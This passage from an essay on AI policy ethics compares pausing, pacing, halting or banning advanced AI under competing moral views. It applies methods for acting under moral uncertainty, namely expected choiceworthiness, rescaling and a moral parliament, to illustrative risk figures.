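Most of the traditions can also support preparing to slow AI down before deciding whether to do so. Two analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend this in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They look for steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, and think good preparation might even let AI advance faster. Inspectors and secure data centres are useful for both a six-month pause late in development and a thirty-year halt. An opponent of all restraint might still object that governments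 tend to use the powers they have.

People who disagree about much else support liability. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that complying with a new law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules.

### Conflicts that remain when the facts are agreed

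Suppose everyone accepts that launching today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Suppose they also accept that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and that a successful launch would end ageing. Under the present-person model, the best delay is eight months, about as long as three of Amodei's longer waiting periods. Under Binder's rule, which counts future generations, it is 29 years, so supporters of that rule would need a policy like the international halt. An ethicist who requires consent cannot name a date until people have voted.

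The consent-based view is not always the most cautious. If the world voted to launch at a 20% risk, someone who cared only about consent would have to accept the result, even though someone counting future generations would strongly object.

The draft international agreement calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, because people accept nothing close to that risk from nuclear power or other industries. On the facts just given, the present-person model implies that AI should be launched immediately at a 10% risk, which is below the model's threshold of 18.6%. Further research on AI would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether to compare the danger with what societies normally permit or with the deaths that ageing will otherwise cause.

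### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Many people who find several of these views plausible still have to choose. The simplest method is to act on the view one finds most likely, but this ignores how much is at stake. A person who is 51% confident in a view that barely distinguishes two options must follow it, even if the option it slightly favours is gravely wrong on the other view. The answer can also depend on how one counts views. Someone with 40% confidence in consequentialism and 35% in Kantianism would act as a consequentialist, but if they counted two kinds of consequentialism separately, at 20% each, they would act as a Kantian.

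In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a given moral view recommends it. One multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each view by one's confidence in that view, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This treats moral uncertainty much as expected value calculations treat uncertainty about facts.

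A hypothetical legislator is divided equally between present-person consequentialism and a rights-based view that forbids exposing people to a risk of death they have not accepted. She believes that launching now carries a 20% risk, which falls by a tenth each year, and that the four policies would lead to a launch now, a launch in two years, a launch in ten years and no launch at all. Nobody will hold a vote on whether to accept the risk. For simplicity, her rights-based view permits blocking a rescue.

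She needs a common unit to add the two views together. One percentage point of risk deprives people of 14 years of life on average (1% of 1,400). Suppose she thinks imposing it without consent is a further wrong, as serious as losing another 14 years.

| Policy | Launch | Average remaining life, in years | Risk imposed without consent | Rights-based score | Average of the two views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
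| Remove barriers | Now | 1,120 | 20% | −280 | 420 |
| Pacing | In 2 years | 1,118 | 16.2% | −227 | 446 |
| International halt | In 10 years | 1,023 | 7.0% | −98 | 463 |
| Ban | Never | 40 | 0% | 0 | 20 |

The halt ranks first overall, although neither view alone ranks it first. Pacing also beats removing barriers by a wide margin, because a two-year delay barely changes average lifespan and cuts the imposed risk by nearly a fifth.

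Her choice depends on how many years of life she counts as equivalent to one point of imposed risk. Below about half a year, she would remove the barriers. Between half a year and 10 years she would choose pacing, from 10 to about 140 years the halt, and above that the ban. She cannot derive the right rate from either view, and some philosophers doubt that there is one.

For views without a common unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling them so that their scores are equally spread out. With these four options, rescaling makes a point of imposed risk equivalent to about 58 years, and the halt still ranks first. But if Congress ruled out the ban, a point would be equivalent to only about 8 years, and pacing would rank first. Removing an option she was never going to choose would change her decision, which is odd. She could avoid this by rescaling over a much wider range of choices,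 but she would have to decide which range.

Bostrom and Ord have developed the idea of a moral parliament, which needs no exchange rate between moral views. One imagines that each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and that the delegates bargain. Suppose that if they fail to agree, a coin toss decides between an immediate launch, which the consequentialists favour, and a ban, which the rights delegates favour. The consequentialists can then expect an average life of 580 years, and the rights delegates can expect a 10% imposed risk. Of the four policies, only the ten-year halt is one that both sides prefer to the toss.

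As in real negotiations, much depends on what happens if talks fail. If failure meant an immediate launch, the consequentialists would already have the best of the four options and no reason to compromise, unless the rights delegates could trade votes on other issues. The rights delegates might, for example, offer to support faster approval of medicines in return for a two-year delay.

### When one view has the largest numbers

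The legislator has given no weight to future generations. Suppose she becomes one-in-a-million confident that they count fully, and suppose that without a catastrophe ten billion people would be alive at any time for a billion years. That is about 1.25 billion years of life for each person alive today. Each percentage point of risk then removes 12.5 million years per person, or 12.5 years after she multiplies by her confidence. The rights-based view, in which she has 50% confidence, contributes only 7 years. If her confidence that future generations count fully were 1%, they would contribute 125,000 years for each point, and the two views she finds plausible would make no practical difference.

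MacAskill and his co-authors reply that small probabilities of large stakes cause the same problem when people are uncertain only about facts, so the problem is not specific to their method. That is true, but it will not reassure someone who already distrusted such gambles. Another reply is to dispute that humanity can expect a billion more years, as Thorstad does. If it could expect only 1,000, the one-in-a-million view would add almost nothing.

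Rescaling the views or giving them seats in a parliament limits the influence of high-stakes views more directly. Delegates with one seat in a million cannot outvote everyone else by claiming astronomical stakes. They can still trade votes, and would probably concede every other issue for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. But these methods also make a view's real stakes count for less. Someone who suspected they were about to destroy a billion-year future might reasonably want that possibility to count for more than its share of seats.

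The same arithmetic can favour other views. If violating an absolute prohibition on killing is infinitely bad, the prohibition would outweigh the entire future for anyone with more than zero confidence in it. Anyone slightly confident in two such prohibitions may also find that they conflict. This suggests that the problem is adding up unlimited amounts, whichever view they come from.

All these methods advise one person about how to handle their own doubts. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, unconditionally, so he would hardly be satisfied if a chief executive gave his view a third of the seats. A rights-based ethicist has a similar objection to the legislator's compromise. The legislator may bargain among her own beliefs, but she may not trade away other people's right not to be endangered.
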